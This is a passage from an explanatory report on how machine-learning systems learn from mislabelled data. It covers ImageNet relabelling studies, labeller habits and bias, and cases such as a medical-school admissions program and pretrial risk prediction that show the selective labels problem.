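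More data of the same kind can't fix this. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) consider problems with *K* possible labels, where the labels on a share ε of inputs carry little or no information about the right answer. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from those labels has an error rate at least ε(*K* − 1)/*K* higher than the best possible program's, however many labels it has. With two labels and a tenth of inputs affected, the difference is 5 percentage points. A program could achieve this if it knew which inputs had unreliable labels and guessed at random on them. Ordinary training that ignores the problem has a worst-case difference of about 10 points, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that ignoring label errors is nearly optimal. Their result doesn't rule out improvement from methods that make further assumptions about the labellers, which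 a later section discusses.

Even when the most common label is right, a program may fail to learn it. Cannings and colleagues simulated two groups of points, with nine in ten in the larger group, and flipped 30 per cent of the labels at random. With more data, two standard methods approached the lowest possible error rate of 7 per cent. Linear discriminant analysis, which fits a bell-shaped cloud to each group and draws a straight line between them, stayed well above that rate.

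The guarantees also cover only whether a label is more likely right than wrong, but many decisions depend on a different probability threshold. With the losses assumed earlier, the rational X-ray reader orders a follow-up scan whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 per cent. Suppose its probabilities came from labellers who make random mistakes on 20 per cent of films. Even on films with no chance of a tumour, 20 per cent of the labels would be "tumour". A reader that took this figure for the chance of disease would send every patient for a scan. Menon and colleagues prove that random mistakes leave the threshold of one half unchanged but move every other threshold by an amount that depends on the error rate.

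### Experiments with wrong labels

The best-known evidence that networks tolerate bad labels comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), by Rolnick, Veit and colleagues. They added randomly labelled examples to three standard collections of correctly labelled pictures. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added 100 random labels for every correct one. Some random labels are right by luck, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, when chance alone would give about 10. The network still recognised more than 90 per cent of new digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network correctly classified more than 85 per cent of new pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the right answer was among the network's top five guesses more than 70 per cent of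 the time.

Rolnick and colleagues suggest that the random labels cancel out because each training step averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in all directions, while those from correct labels point the same way and add up. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made the networks more robust.

Two conditions made the experiments easier for the networks. First, the researchers kept the number of correct labels fixed while they added wrong ones, whereas in practice a careless labeller replaces correct labels with wrong ones. The number of correct labels mattered a great deal. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were fifty. Second, the wrong labels could depend on a picture's category but never on the individual picture.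 In one test, the researchers made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right one, which matches the limit given by the tipping-point calculation.

Oyen and colleagues later tested labelling mistakes that depend on the input. They trained small networks on artificial data, points on a plane in up to ten overlapping categories. With uniform and category-dependent mistakes, accuracy collapsed close to the predicted tipping points. They then tested the arrangement that was most harmful according to their theory, in which the mistakes are concentrated on points deep inside a category and all give the label of the likeliest rival. Accuracy fell substantially with only 10 or 20 per cent of labels wrong, even for methods designed to cope with wrong labels. They expect real labellers to err mostly on ambiguous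 cases near the border between categories, where a mistake does less harm. Mislabelling a subtle fracture is harmful in the same way as their worst case, because the bone is definitely broken but labellers consistently mark it as unbroken.

Ordinary training can work well even when the labels contain real human mistakes. Zhu and colleagues used CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR photographs labelled by crowd workers. They took a network that had learned to represent images without any labels and trained a simple classifier on its representations, without correcting for label errors. This gave the best results reported at the time. However, crowd workers labelling cats and lorries probably share few mistakes, so the result doesn't carry over to radiology.

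### Where labellers' mistakes come from

Whether more labellers would help depends on why the existing ones went wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from psychological testing and survey research to separate the causes. They write the error that labeller *i* makes on item *j* on occasion *t* as

ε*ᵢⱼₜ* = β*ⱼ* + ρ*ᵢ* + σ*ᵢⱼₜ*.

Here β is the item's difficulty, as when a photograph is blurred or a sentence has two meanings. ρ is the labeller's tendency, which covers lasting traits such as expertise or strictness. σ is situational noise, for example from tiredness or distraction.

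Situational noise is random error, and a vote among several labellers tends to cancel it. A vote cancels personal tendencies only if the labellers have different ones. If a hospital has one radiologist label all its films, the program will learn that radiologist's habits as if they were facts about bones. Labellers make more mistakes on difficult items, and a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them make.

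Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, a set of 500 sentence pairs. Four labellers decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same people judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing who had written it. Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most favourable judgements as correct and estimated how much the odds of departing from it varied. The odds varied most between sentence pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.30 between labellers and 0.22 between occasions. The odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous pairs, while sentence length and shared vocabulary made almost no difference.

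Two of these results are weaker than they look. Chew and colleagues counted a pair as ambiguous if the labellers had accepted more than one label for it, so the ninefold figure partly restates the fact that people disagreed. The two "occasions" were the researchers' two scorings of each original answer, one based on the label alone and one that also considered the explanation, so the figure of 0.22 reflects a difference between scoring methods and is little evidence about tiredness or distraction.

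They also reran the analysis, counting a labeller as wrong only if they later rejected their own explanation. Differences between sentence pairs almost vanished, with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the standard deviation between labellers rose to 1.19. People were also somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous pairs. Chew and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement in VariErr comes from people reading the sentences in different but consistent ways. Four labellers are too few to show how much people differ in general. But if the conclusion is right, some of these questions have no single correct answer, and *p*(label | *x*) describes them better than any one label. The most-common-label rule would then discard a legitimate reading along with the mistakes.

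Neither analysis can detect an error that all the labellers share. If all four misread a sentence in the same way and stand by that reading two months later, they are right under both definitions. To find such errors, researchers need evidence other than the labellers' opinions, such as a later scan that shows the break clearly.

### Memorising individual labels

The argument so far assumes that a program learns from many labels on similar inputs, but most training sets contain each picture once, with one label, and a large network can memorise it. Early experiments, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) summarises, showed that ordinary networks can learn an entire dataset whose labels are random. Arpit and colleagues then found that networks learn simple patterns first and fit the wrong labels later. Engineers use this by stopping training early, or by treating examples whose loss stays high as probably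 mislabelled.

Memorising wrong labels changes how a network classifies new pictures. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, then relabelled 30 per cent of the cats as objects, which made only 3 per cent of all the labels wrong. They trained a network until it matched every training label. On new pictures, it classified about 30 per cent of the cats as objects but hardly ever made this mistake with other animals, although none of its training pictures was labelled as a cat.

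The network should have called every cat an animal under the most-common-label rule, since 70 per cent of the cats were labelled that way. Instead it behaved as if it were drawing answers in proportion to the labels, even though the researchers always took its top answer. A much simpler program, which gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture, shows how this can happen. For about three cats in ten, that training picture will be a mislabelled cat. Nakkiran and Bansal prove a version of their claim for this program and conjecture that it holds for networks. If it does, an X-ray program that had memorised one label per film in the invented hospital would be right about 75 per cent of the time, not 90.

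A network can memorise wrong answers and still contain a way to work out the right ones. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, trained small networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap round to zero at 113 as hours do at 12. They replaced up to 80 per cent of the training answers with random wrong ones. Large networks memorised these and also got many new sums wrong. But the weights of each neuron also formed a wave pattern, which is how such networks represent this kind of addition. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the networks answered new sums almost perfectly. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports that language models trained on four-digit addition with a few wrong answers still computed the correct answer in their internal layers after memorising a wrong one.

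Liu and Lu also found that their networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones at the very start of training, the reverse of what Arpit and colleagues reported. A small network trained on handwritten digits did the same. This could matter in practice because early stopping relies on networks learning the correct labels first. However, the difference in speed was modest, and Liu and Lu used the whole dataset at every step, while engineers normally use small batches.

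In both arithmetic experiments the wrong answers followed no pattern, so the rule of addition was the only regularity for the networks to learn. When many labellers make the same error, a network can learn that error as a rule too. If 70 per cent of radiologists write "clear" on films with a certain faint line, a network can learn that such lines mean "clear" in the same way as it learns anything else about bones, and removing the memorised labels would not remove that rule.

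## Which labelling mistakes do trained systems copy?

Trained systems copy labelling mistakes that follow a pattern in the input, such as the same wrong name on most pictures of a certain kind, but far fewer of those that follow no pattern. The evidence comes from researchers who relabelled well-known datasets and compared systems' answers with both the old and new labels.

### Finding the wrong labels

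ImageNet's builders found errors in 0.3 per cent of the test images they checked. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, put the rate at about 6 per cent. They examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of pictures, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they used confident learning to choose which labels people should check.

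Confident learning starts with a network that estimates the probability of each possible label for an item without seeing that item's own label. It then estimates how many labels are wrong. A picture labelled "tiger" counts as a probable cheetah if the network gives "cheetah" a probability at least as high as the average for pictures labelled "cheetah". If this count gives an estimate of 5,000 wrong labels, the method flags the 5,000 items on which the probability of the given label falls furthest below that of the most probable other label.

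Five workers on Mechanical Turk then looked at each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they looked at only a sample. They said whether the item matched the given label, the label the network predicted, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers chose it. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong by this test. The estimated error rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for the handwritten digits of MNIST to about 10 per cent for QuickDraw, a collection of sketches, and averaged at least 3.3 per cent.

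In ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images. For 1,428 of these images, most workers agreed that the network's label should replace the original. In another 597, they saw both the object the original label named and the one the network's label named, so the builders' own check would have passed the original labels. For the rest, they chose neither label or reached no majority.

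The 3.3 per cent is a minimum because the workers saw only flagged items. To find out what the method had missed, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's thousand categories. They judged 16 per cent of these images wrongly labelled, which suggests a total for ImageNet nearer 20 per cent. But in more than half of these errors, both labels again applied to the image, and only 3.2 per cent of the unflagged images reviewed had a clearly better label.

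Careless checking inflated some of the estimates. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated the check on two collections of reviews, with safeguards against workers who rushed. Confirmed errors fell from 725 to 541 among 1,310 flagged film reviews, and from 732 to 510 among 1,000 flagged product reviews. Even when the first workers had agreed on a replacement label, the original was not always wrong. They had agreed on one for 302 product reviews, but only 142 of these still had an agreed replacement after the second check, and the new workers judged that 117 had been correctly labelled from the start.

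### Larger networks match more of the wrong labels

Northcutt and colleagues next tested 34 ImageNet networks on the images that had an agreed replacement label. NASNet, a large network, ranked first when scored against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. Thirteen networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same tendency.

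Part of this reversal is automatic, since a network that matches the wrong label on an image can't also match the right one. But this doesn't explain why the larger networks matched the wrong labels more often. They can't have memorised those labels, because the images were from the test set. A network is likely to match a wrong label on a new image only if similar training images are mislabelled in the same way, and a larger network can fit such patterns more closely. Northcutt and colleagues also suggest that designers had chosen the newer, larger networks for their scores on the original test labels, but they did not separate the two explanations.

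The selection of images may have exaggerated the result. A ResNet-50 network flagged the suspect ImageNet labels, and each corrected label was the one it had predicted. This gave similar networks an advantage on the corrected labels, where ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 took the first two places.

On the full test set, correcting the labels left the ranking of the networks essentially unchanged. Images with an agreed replacement label made up only 2.9 per cent of the set, too few to outweigh the larger networks' better performance on the rest. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such images made up about 9 per cent. They expect many datasets that companies collect for their own use to contain more errors than these carefully built collections.

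### How ImageNet's procedure produced patterns

Many of ImageNet's mistakes follow a pattern because the workers who checked the search engines' pictures were asked only whether each picture showed a given category, without knowing what the other categories were. A worker asked whether a picture shows a certain breed of terrier, who doesn't know that ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier, will probably say yes to any similar dog.

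Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated this task on 10,000 images in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), with several possible labels for each image. For nearly 40 per cent of the images, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. They accepted far fewer labels when they saw the candidates side by side and had to choose one for each object. The original labels were therefore often determined by the search engine, and the procedure made it hard for workers to correct them.

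The procedure also gave one label to pictures that contain several objects. Tsipras and colleagues found objects from more than one category in over a fifth of the images. In nearly a third of those, most workers disagreed with ImageNet about which object was the main one. Networks still gave ImageNet's label much more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. For example, people tend to see a military uniform in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, but the networks answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues think the networks have learned that uniforms are common in pictures with that label, while the helmets are rare in pictures labelled "military uniform".

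Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, measured how much networks gain from such regularities. They took 24,889 test images on which a group of networks had not all agreed with ImageNet's label, and asked five people about each label the networks or ImageNet had proposed. An image could now have several correct labels. They then calculated how often a program would match ImageNet's original label if it knew all the correct labels for an image and picked one at random. The table compares this rate with that of Noisy Student, one of the best networks of the time.

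| Category | Random choice among correct labels | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer | 30% | 71% |
| Convertible | 73% | 98% |
| Cucumber | 74% | 93% |
| Swing | 88% | 100% |

Most pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories, so "desktop computer" and "monitor" are both correct answers for such a picture. Noisy Student gains its extra 41 percentage points by predicting which correct answer the labelling procedure picked, which doesn't help someone who wants to know what is in a photograph.

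Some ImageNet categories mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook". Tsipras and colleagues found that networks could tell some confusing pairs of categories apart, probably because the search engine had returned different pictures for the two names. On other pairs, no network did much better than chance, probably because the search results had mixed the two categories and left no consistent difference to learn.

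Wrong labels also did more harm the longer a network trained. When Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for ten times the usual period, its accuracy on their new labels fell from 82.5 to 81.6 per cent. They then removed the roughly 10 per cent of training images whose labels disagreed with a stronger network's prediction, and let the ResNet-50 give several labels to one image. With these changes, the long training raised accuracy to 84.1 per cent.

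### Artificial mistakes and human ones

Many experiments on wrong labels, including those by Rolnick and colleagues, use computer-generated mistakes. Chong and colleagues compared these with real human mistakes. Their main test used 1,827 tweets in which experts, and later crowd workers, had labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The researchers treated the experts' labels as correct and made several versions of the data, replacing up to 20 per cent of the labels with wrong ones. The wrong labels were either the crowd workers' own mistakes or artificial ones, which were random or followed the usual confusions between categories. They trained a language model on each version and scored it against both the altered labels and the experts' labels.

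The model's accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high even when the altered labels contained many artificial mistakes. It fell steadily as the share of human mistakes grew, but accuracy on the altered labels often appeared to rise, so someone who had only those labels would have thought the model was improving.

The hardest version used the crowd's majority answer wherever it differed from the experts', which made 20.5 per cent of the labels wrong. The model then scored 89.3 per cent on the crowd's labels but 82.0 per cent on the experts'. These figures give a rough minimum for how much it copied. A model that was always right would have matched the crowd on only 79.5 per cent of words. To reach 89.3 per cent, the model must have repeated the crowd's mistake on at least another 9.8 per cent of words, which is nearly half of all the crowd's mistakes. (This assumes that the test tweets had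 the same share of mistakes as the whole collection.)

When individual workers' mistakes made 5 per cent of the labels wrong, the model again scored 89.3 per cent on the altered labels. But this time it scored 92.8 per cent on the experts' labels, so the measured score was too low.

Chong and colleagues attribute the harm done by human labelling mistakes to the mistakes' connection with the text. If the word "like" in a tweet is mislabelled at random, a model learns nothing it can apply to other tweets. But if most workers mistakenly call "like" a verb whenever it follows a certain kind of word, the model can learn this as a rule of English. Averaging more workers' answers would only reinforce the rule, because they share the error.

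### Habits of labellers

A regularity can also come from a single labeller. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three language datasets in which crowd workers had written the examples. Models did better when the input included who had written each example, and they could identify the most productive writers from the text. They often did worse on examples by people whose work was not in the training data. Choosing test examples at random, as is usual, conceals this problem because the same people's work ends up in both the training and test sets. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for each.

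Experts also have personal labelling habits. For *How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020), Wilm, Bertram and colleagues asked twelve veterinary pathologists to mark every dividing cell in the same 50 images of dog tumours. One marked 1,324 cells and another 4,412. The researchers trained networks on each pathologist's labels and tested them on the cells that at least seven of the twelve had marked. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect detection and falls with missed cells and false alarms. The networks scored between 0.625 and 0.763, with a median of 0.726. Training on the majority view of three pathologists raised the median to 0.75 and made the results more consistent, but using eleven pathologists raised it only to 0.763. Because the test labels were also a majority view, the experiment could show that voting removes personal habits but could not detect mistakes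 that most pathologists make.

When labellers share a habit, systems that copy it can harm a whole group of people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined collections of tweets that labellers had marked as offensive or harmless. The labellers had marked tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, as offensive more often than other tweets, and classifiers trained on these labels did the same. Among tweets that the labellers had called harmless, one classifier flagged 46 per cent of those in African American English as offensive, against 9 per cent of those in the English more typical of white users. The classifier had therefore extended the labellers' habit to tweets that they had not marked as offensive.

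Sap and colleagues also found in an experiment that labellers were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive when their attention was drawn to the tweet's likely dialect. This suggests that some of the original labels came from misreading the dialect, although people can also reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is offensive. A later section discusses questions with no single right answer.

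### Objects that nobody labelled

Labellers also leave things out. An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it, and it learns from boxes people have drawn. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four standard collections, with at least eleven people judging the class of each object. In all four, missing boxes were the most common error and wrong names were rare. The number of labelled objects rose by 5 per cent in Cityscapes (street scenes), 40 per cent in COCO (everyday scenes) and 60 per cent in KITTI (filmed from a car). Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together. Of the 16,219 objects missing in COCO, 2,685 were at least 40 pixels high and were ones that labellers identified with high confidence.

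Detectors trained on KITTI appear to have learned to leave out what its labellers left out. RT-DETR scored 78.5 out of 100 on the original labels but only 27.3 on the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a written description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first, probably because the new labels included objects it was already finding. But KITTI's makers had deliberately excluded some regions of the pictures, so RT-DETR had partly learned a convention rather than a mistake. Scores changed much less on the other collections, and Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings overall as largely stable.

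They also measured the effect of showing labellers a proposed answer, as ImageNet's builders had done. For kitchen objects in COCO, the proposal raised the share of people who chose that answer by about 17 percentage points. In KITTI, where the classes are easier to tell apart, it did not raise the share.

### Language models as checkers

Language models can often be used to find labellers' mistakes, even though they can also learn them. Chong and colleagues trained a small group of language models on a dataset and ranked the test items by loss, starting with those whose given labels the models assigned the lowest probability. People then checked the list from the top. Among the first 1,310 film reviews, 69 per cent of the labels were wrong, compared with 41 per cent of the same number flagged by confident learning with a simpler model.

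This advantage almost disappeared when the errors in the tweet labels were the crowd's majority mistakes. In that test, 48 per cent of the items at the top of the list were errors, against 44 per cent with confident learning, probably because the models had learned those mistakes in training and so gave the wrong labels a high probability. Penquitt and colleagues found a similar weakness in tools for finding errors in object labels. Several tools that had worked on artificial mistakes did worse on real ones than a simple list of a detector's most confident disagreements with the labels.

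A model that has never trained on a dataset's labels should be less likely to share their mistakes. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, gave four such language models pairs of texts from four existing datasets and asked whether the second text in each pair was consistent with the first. Where the models' combined answer differed from the dataset's label, two of the researchers judged the pair without seeing either answer. They found errors in 6 to 21 per cent of the labels, depending on the dataset. Where the models disagreed with a label with more than 95 per cent confidence, the label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

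The corrections changed the ranking of nine models. The researchers scored each model by how reliably it rated consistent pairs above inconsistent ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. GPT-4, which had not trained on these datasets' labels for the task, rose from 0.81 to 0.93 and from third place to first. DeBERTa, a smaller model that the researchers had trained on the original labels, fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and from second place to eighth.

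Some of GPT-4's rise comes from the correction method. The researchers reconsidered only the labels that language models had disputed, so a correction always moved the label towards the language models' combined answer, which included GPT-4's. Mistakes that the labellers and the language models shared stayed in the answer key. DeBERTa's fall is better evidence of copying, because a model that had not learned the labellers' mistakes should have gained from their removal.

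### When systems outgrow the answer key

A system that is always right loses a mark wherever the answer key is wrong, so another system can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes. Once systems come close to the always-right system's score, a further rise may mean that they are getting better at the task or only at predicting the key.

By 2020, two networks were slightly more accurate than ImageNet's original labels, as judged against new labels from Beyer and colleagues. The original labels were right on 90.02 per cent of images, Noisy Student on 90.55 per cent and BiT-L on 90.54 per cent. BiT-L was used to help propose the new labels, which could have favoured it, but Noisy Student was not. Among the weaker half of the networks, a gain of one percentage point on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, it came with a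 gain of only 0.51 points. Beyer and colleagues attribute part of the difference to networks learning the quirks of the labelling procedure.

A better answer key would solve the problem, but it is hard to make one without a lot of expert time. Chong and colleagues warn that a key corrected with a model's help may favour similar models. This is also the difficulty with ResNet-18's first place and GPT-4's rise. Tsipras and colleagues found that crowd workers accepted the best networks' answers almost as often as ImageNet's own labels, so their votes can no longer reliably show whether a further gain on ImageNet is real. The experts who reviewed ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues spent an average of 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for a crowd worker. At that pace, one expert would need about 930 hours to check all 50,000 images once.

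## What if the label answers a different question from the one that matters?

A label can record a person's answer accurately and still be bad to copy, because the person was answering a different question from the one the system's users care about. Most of the wrong labels described so far were factual mistakes, such as the wrong name for an animal, which an expert with enough time could correct. An expert would find nothing to correct in the labels in this section, because they record what they were meant to record.

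### A program that agreed with the selectors

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and one of its selectors, began writing a program to screen applications. The selectors rejected about three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone, and about 70 per cent of those interviewed got an offer, so the first screening decided most cases. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wanted to save time and have every form judged the same way, so he studied how he and his colleagues chose applicants, then wrote rules that mimicked their choices.

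Lowry and Macpherson (1988) later described the result in a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A blot on the profession*. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a "90-95% correlation" with the selection panel's gradings. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection. Franglen fitted the rules by hand, so this was not machine learning in the present sense, but the panel's gradings served as the labels and agreement with them as the test.

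The rules took account of sex and race. The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. In 1986 two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated racial discrimination. A higher score was worse, and the commission found that a non-European name could add 15 points and that being a woman added three on average. Collier (2020), in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder*, recalls asking an administrator to enter the same application twice, once as a white man's and once as a non-white woman's. The scores were 19 and 37, a difference equal to the two penalties combined, and only the man would have got an interview.

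The commission found the school guilty of discrimination. Each year as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. But as Lowry and Macpherson put it, the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". St George's also had a better record than most London medical schools. About 12 per cent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. The commission could prove discrimination at St George's partly because the school had written its penalties into a program that investigators could read.

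Franglen's test could not have revealed the problem, because a program that ignored names and sex would have agreed with the panel less often. When an internal committee asked about the rules for name and birthplace, Franglen replied that he had derived them from data on earlier admissions. This was true, but the data showed whom the panel would interview, and the school needed to know who would make a good doctor.

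### Asking for facts and applying the rule by program

One way to avoid copying biased decisions is to ask labellers only for facts and let a program apply the rule. For example, a website that bans obscene comments could ask people whether each comment contains obscene language and treat every "yes" as a violation. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly whether a comment breaks the rule.

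The researchers invented four rules: a dress code, a school meals policy, a policy on dogs in flats and a set of guidelines for an online forum. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each rule, the researchers gathered 2,000 pictures or short texts and recruited workers on Mechanical Turk. For each item, twenty workers who had not seen the rule said whether each of the three features was present. If a worker reported any of the features, the researchers counted that as a violation. Another twenty workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified their answer.

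The factual questions produced more violations under all four rules. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' answers differed by more than chance would explain on 37.8 per cent of the meals and 3.5 per cent of the comments. The differences were usually larger on items that people found hard to classify.

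Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers. A worker who wrongly says "yes" to each of three features 5 per cent of the time will report at least one feature on 1 − 0.95³ = 14 per cent of harmless items, while a worker who answers a single question about the rule has only one chance to make this mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation, because workers judging the rule also reported the individual features less often in 11 cases out of 12. The gap also remained when the researchers told a third group what the features were for, such as that the clothes were for an office or school.

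Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounts to an accusation. The expected-loss calculation for the X-ray reader shows how this could work. Suppose a worker thinks there is a probability *p* that a dog counts as large. A wrongful accusation carries a loss of *A*, and a missed violation a loss of *B*. Reporting a violation has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*A* is less than *pB*, which means when

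*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful accusation is three times as bad as the other error, the threshold is 0.75. Someone describing a dog with a *p* of 0.6 would then call it "large", while someone enforcing the rule would accept it. On this account, both groups see the same dog and neither makes a mistake. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly.

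The researchers then trained one set of models on the labels built from factual answers and another on direct judgements, and tested both on new items that people had judged directly. Under every rule, the models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise or removing 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

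This comparison counts the direct judgements as correct, but the workers who saw the rule may have been too lenient, and applying the rule to the factual labels may have given the right answers. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which procedure is better, though they point out that many human institutions don't settle the facts first. Juries, for example, usually give a verdict without a separate report on what happened. The workers were also judging invented rules with nothing at stake, so the size of the gap could be quite different in a real court or on a real website.

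### Pain instead of a radiologist's grade

The factual labels in that experiment were still opinions. An outcome label records what happened, such as whether a patient was in pain or whether a defendant missed a court date. Training on outcomes can therefore reveal mistakes that all the labellers share.

Doctors grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis, for example, from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale in the 1950s by studying white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays have the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grade may leave out painful damage in the knee.

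Pierson, Cutler and colleagues tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a neural network on knee X-rays from a study of 4,172 American patients, using each patient's own pain score as the label instead of the radiologist's grade. They measured how much of the racial gap in pain the network's predictions and the radiologist's grades each explained. For example, if Black patients report pain 10 points worse on average, and the gap is still 9.1 points among patients with the same grade, the grade explains 9 per cent of the gap.

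The radiologists' grades explained 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions explained 43 per cent. A network trained to reproduce the grades perfectly would still have explained only 9 per cent. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* notes that Pierson and colleagues built their program to remedy a health disparity, while most discussion of such programs had been about how they make disparities worse.

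The network saw only the X-rays, so its success suggests that they contain information about pain that the grades omit. This result doesn't show which features of the knee cause the pain, or that patients with high scores would benefit from surgery. Pain scores also depend on how people describe their pain. But a doctor who treats knees wants to relieve pain, so the patient's report is closer to the aim of treatment than the grade is.

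### Missed court dates instead of judges' decisions

In New York City, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. State law tells judges to base this decision on the risk that the defendant won't return to court. A program trained on their past decisions would learn whom judges tend to jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) instead trained a program to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date, using information such as age, current charge and criminal record.

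The judges' decisions often differed from these predictions. They released 48.5 per cent of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56.3 per cent of those released missed a court date. The researchers then simulated using the program to rank all the defendants by risk and jailing those at the top. Jailing the same number of people in this way would have reduced crime, which the researchers use as a general term that includes missed court dates, by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, the number in jail could have fallen by 18.5 to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime.

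A judge might care about something besides missed court dates, so these figures alone don't show that the judges were wrong. A judge might release a risky defendant who would otherwise lose a job or the care of a child. That judge could be acting rationally, by the textbook definition, for a different objective. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, who analysed 758,027 of the city's pretrial decisions. He found that at least 32 per cent of judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Different values therefore don't seem to explain all the judges' decisions, though the test can't show that the remaining judges decided well.

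### Outcomes that nobody sees

The simulated gains span a wide range because no one knows what the jailed defendants would have done. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so the records contain outcomes only for people judges released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it arises whenever an earlier decision determines whose outcome is known.

| Setting | Decision | Outcome known only for |
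|---|---|---|
| Courts | Release or jail | Defendants whom a judge released |
| Medicine | Test or don't test | Patients whom a doctor tested |
| Lending | Grant or refuse a loan | Applicants who received a loan |
| Child protection | Investigate a report or not | Reports that staff investigated |
| Medical school | Admit or reject | Students whom the school admitted |

The missing outcomes do more harm than they would if the decisions had been random, because judges also use information that the records leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in court. Suppose 100 defendants look identical on paper. Fifty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, and 10 per cent of these defendants would miss their court date. Half of the other fifty would miss theirs. The judge sees the relatives and releases only the first fifty.

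The records now show that 10 per cent of such defendants miss their court date, but if the judge had released all 100, the figure would have been 30 per cent. In symbols, the program learns P(missed date | *x*, released), where *x* is the recorded information, while a court deciding whom to release needs P(missed date | *x*). If the court told the program to release anyone whose predicted risk was below 20 per cent, it would release all 100. Thirty would then miss their date, compared with five under the judge. Grading the program on past cases wouldn't reveal the error, because those records have the same gap. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded factors leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

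Researchers can at least work out how wrong the records could be. In the example, all fifty jailed defendants might have returned to court, or none might have, so the true rate is between 5 and 55 per cent. Kleinberg and colleagues obtained the lower figures in their ranges, 14.4 and 18.5 per cent, in a similar way. They made the assumption least favourable to the program, in effect that every jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released, and the program still did better than the judges.

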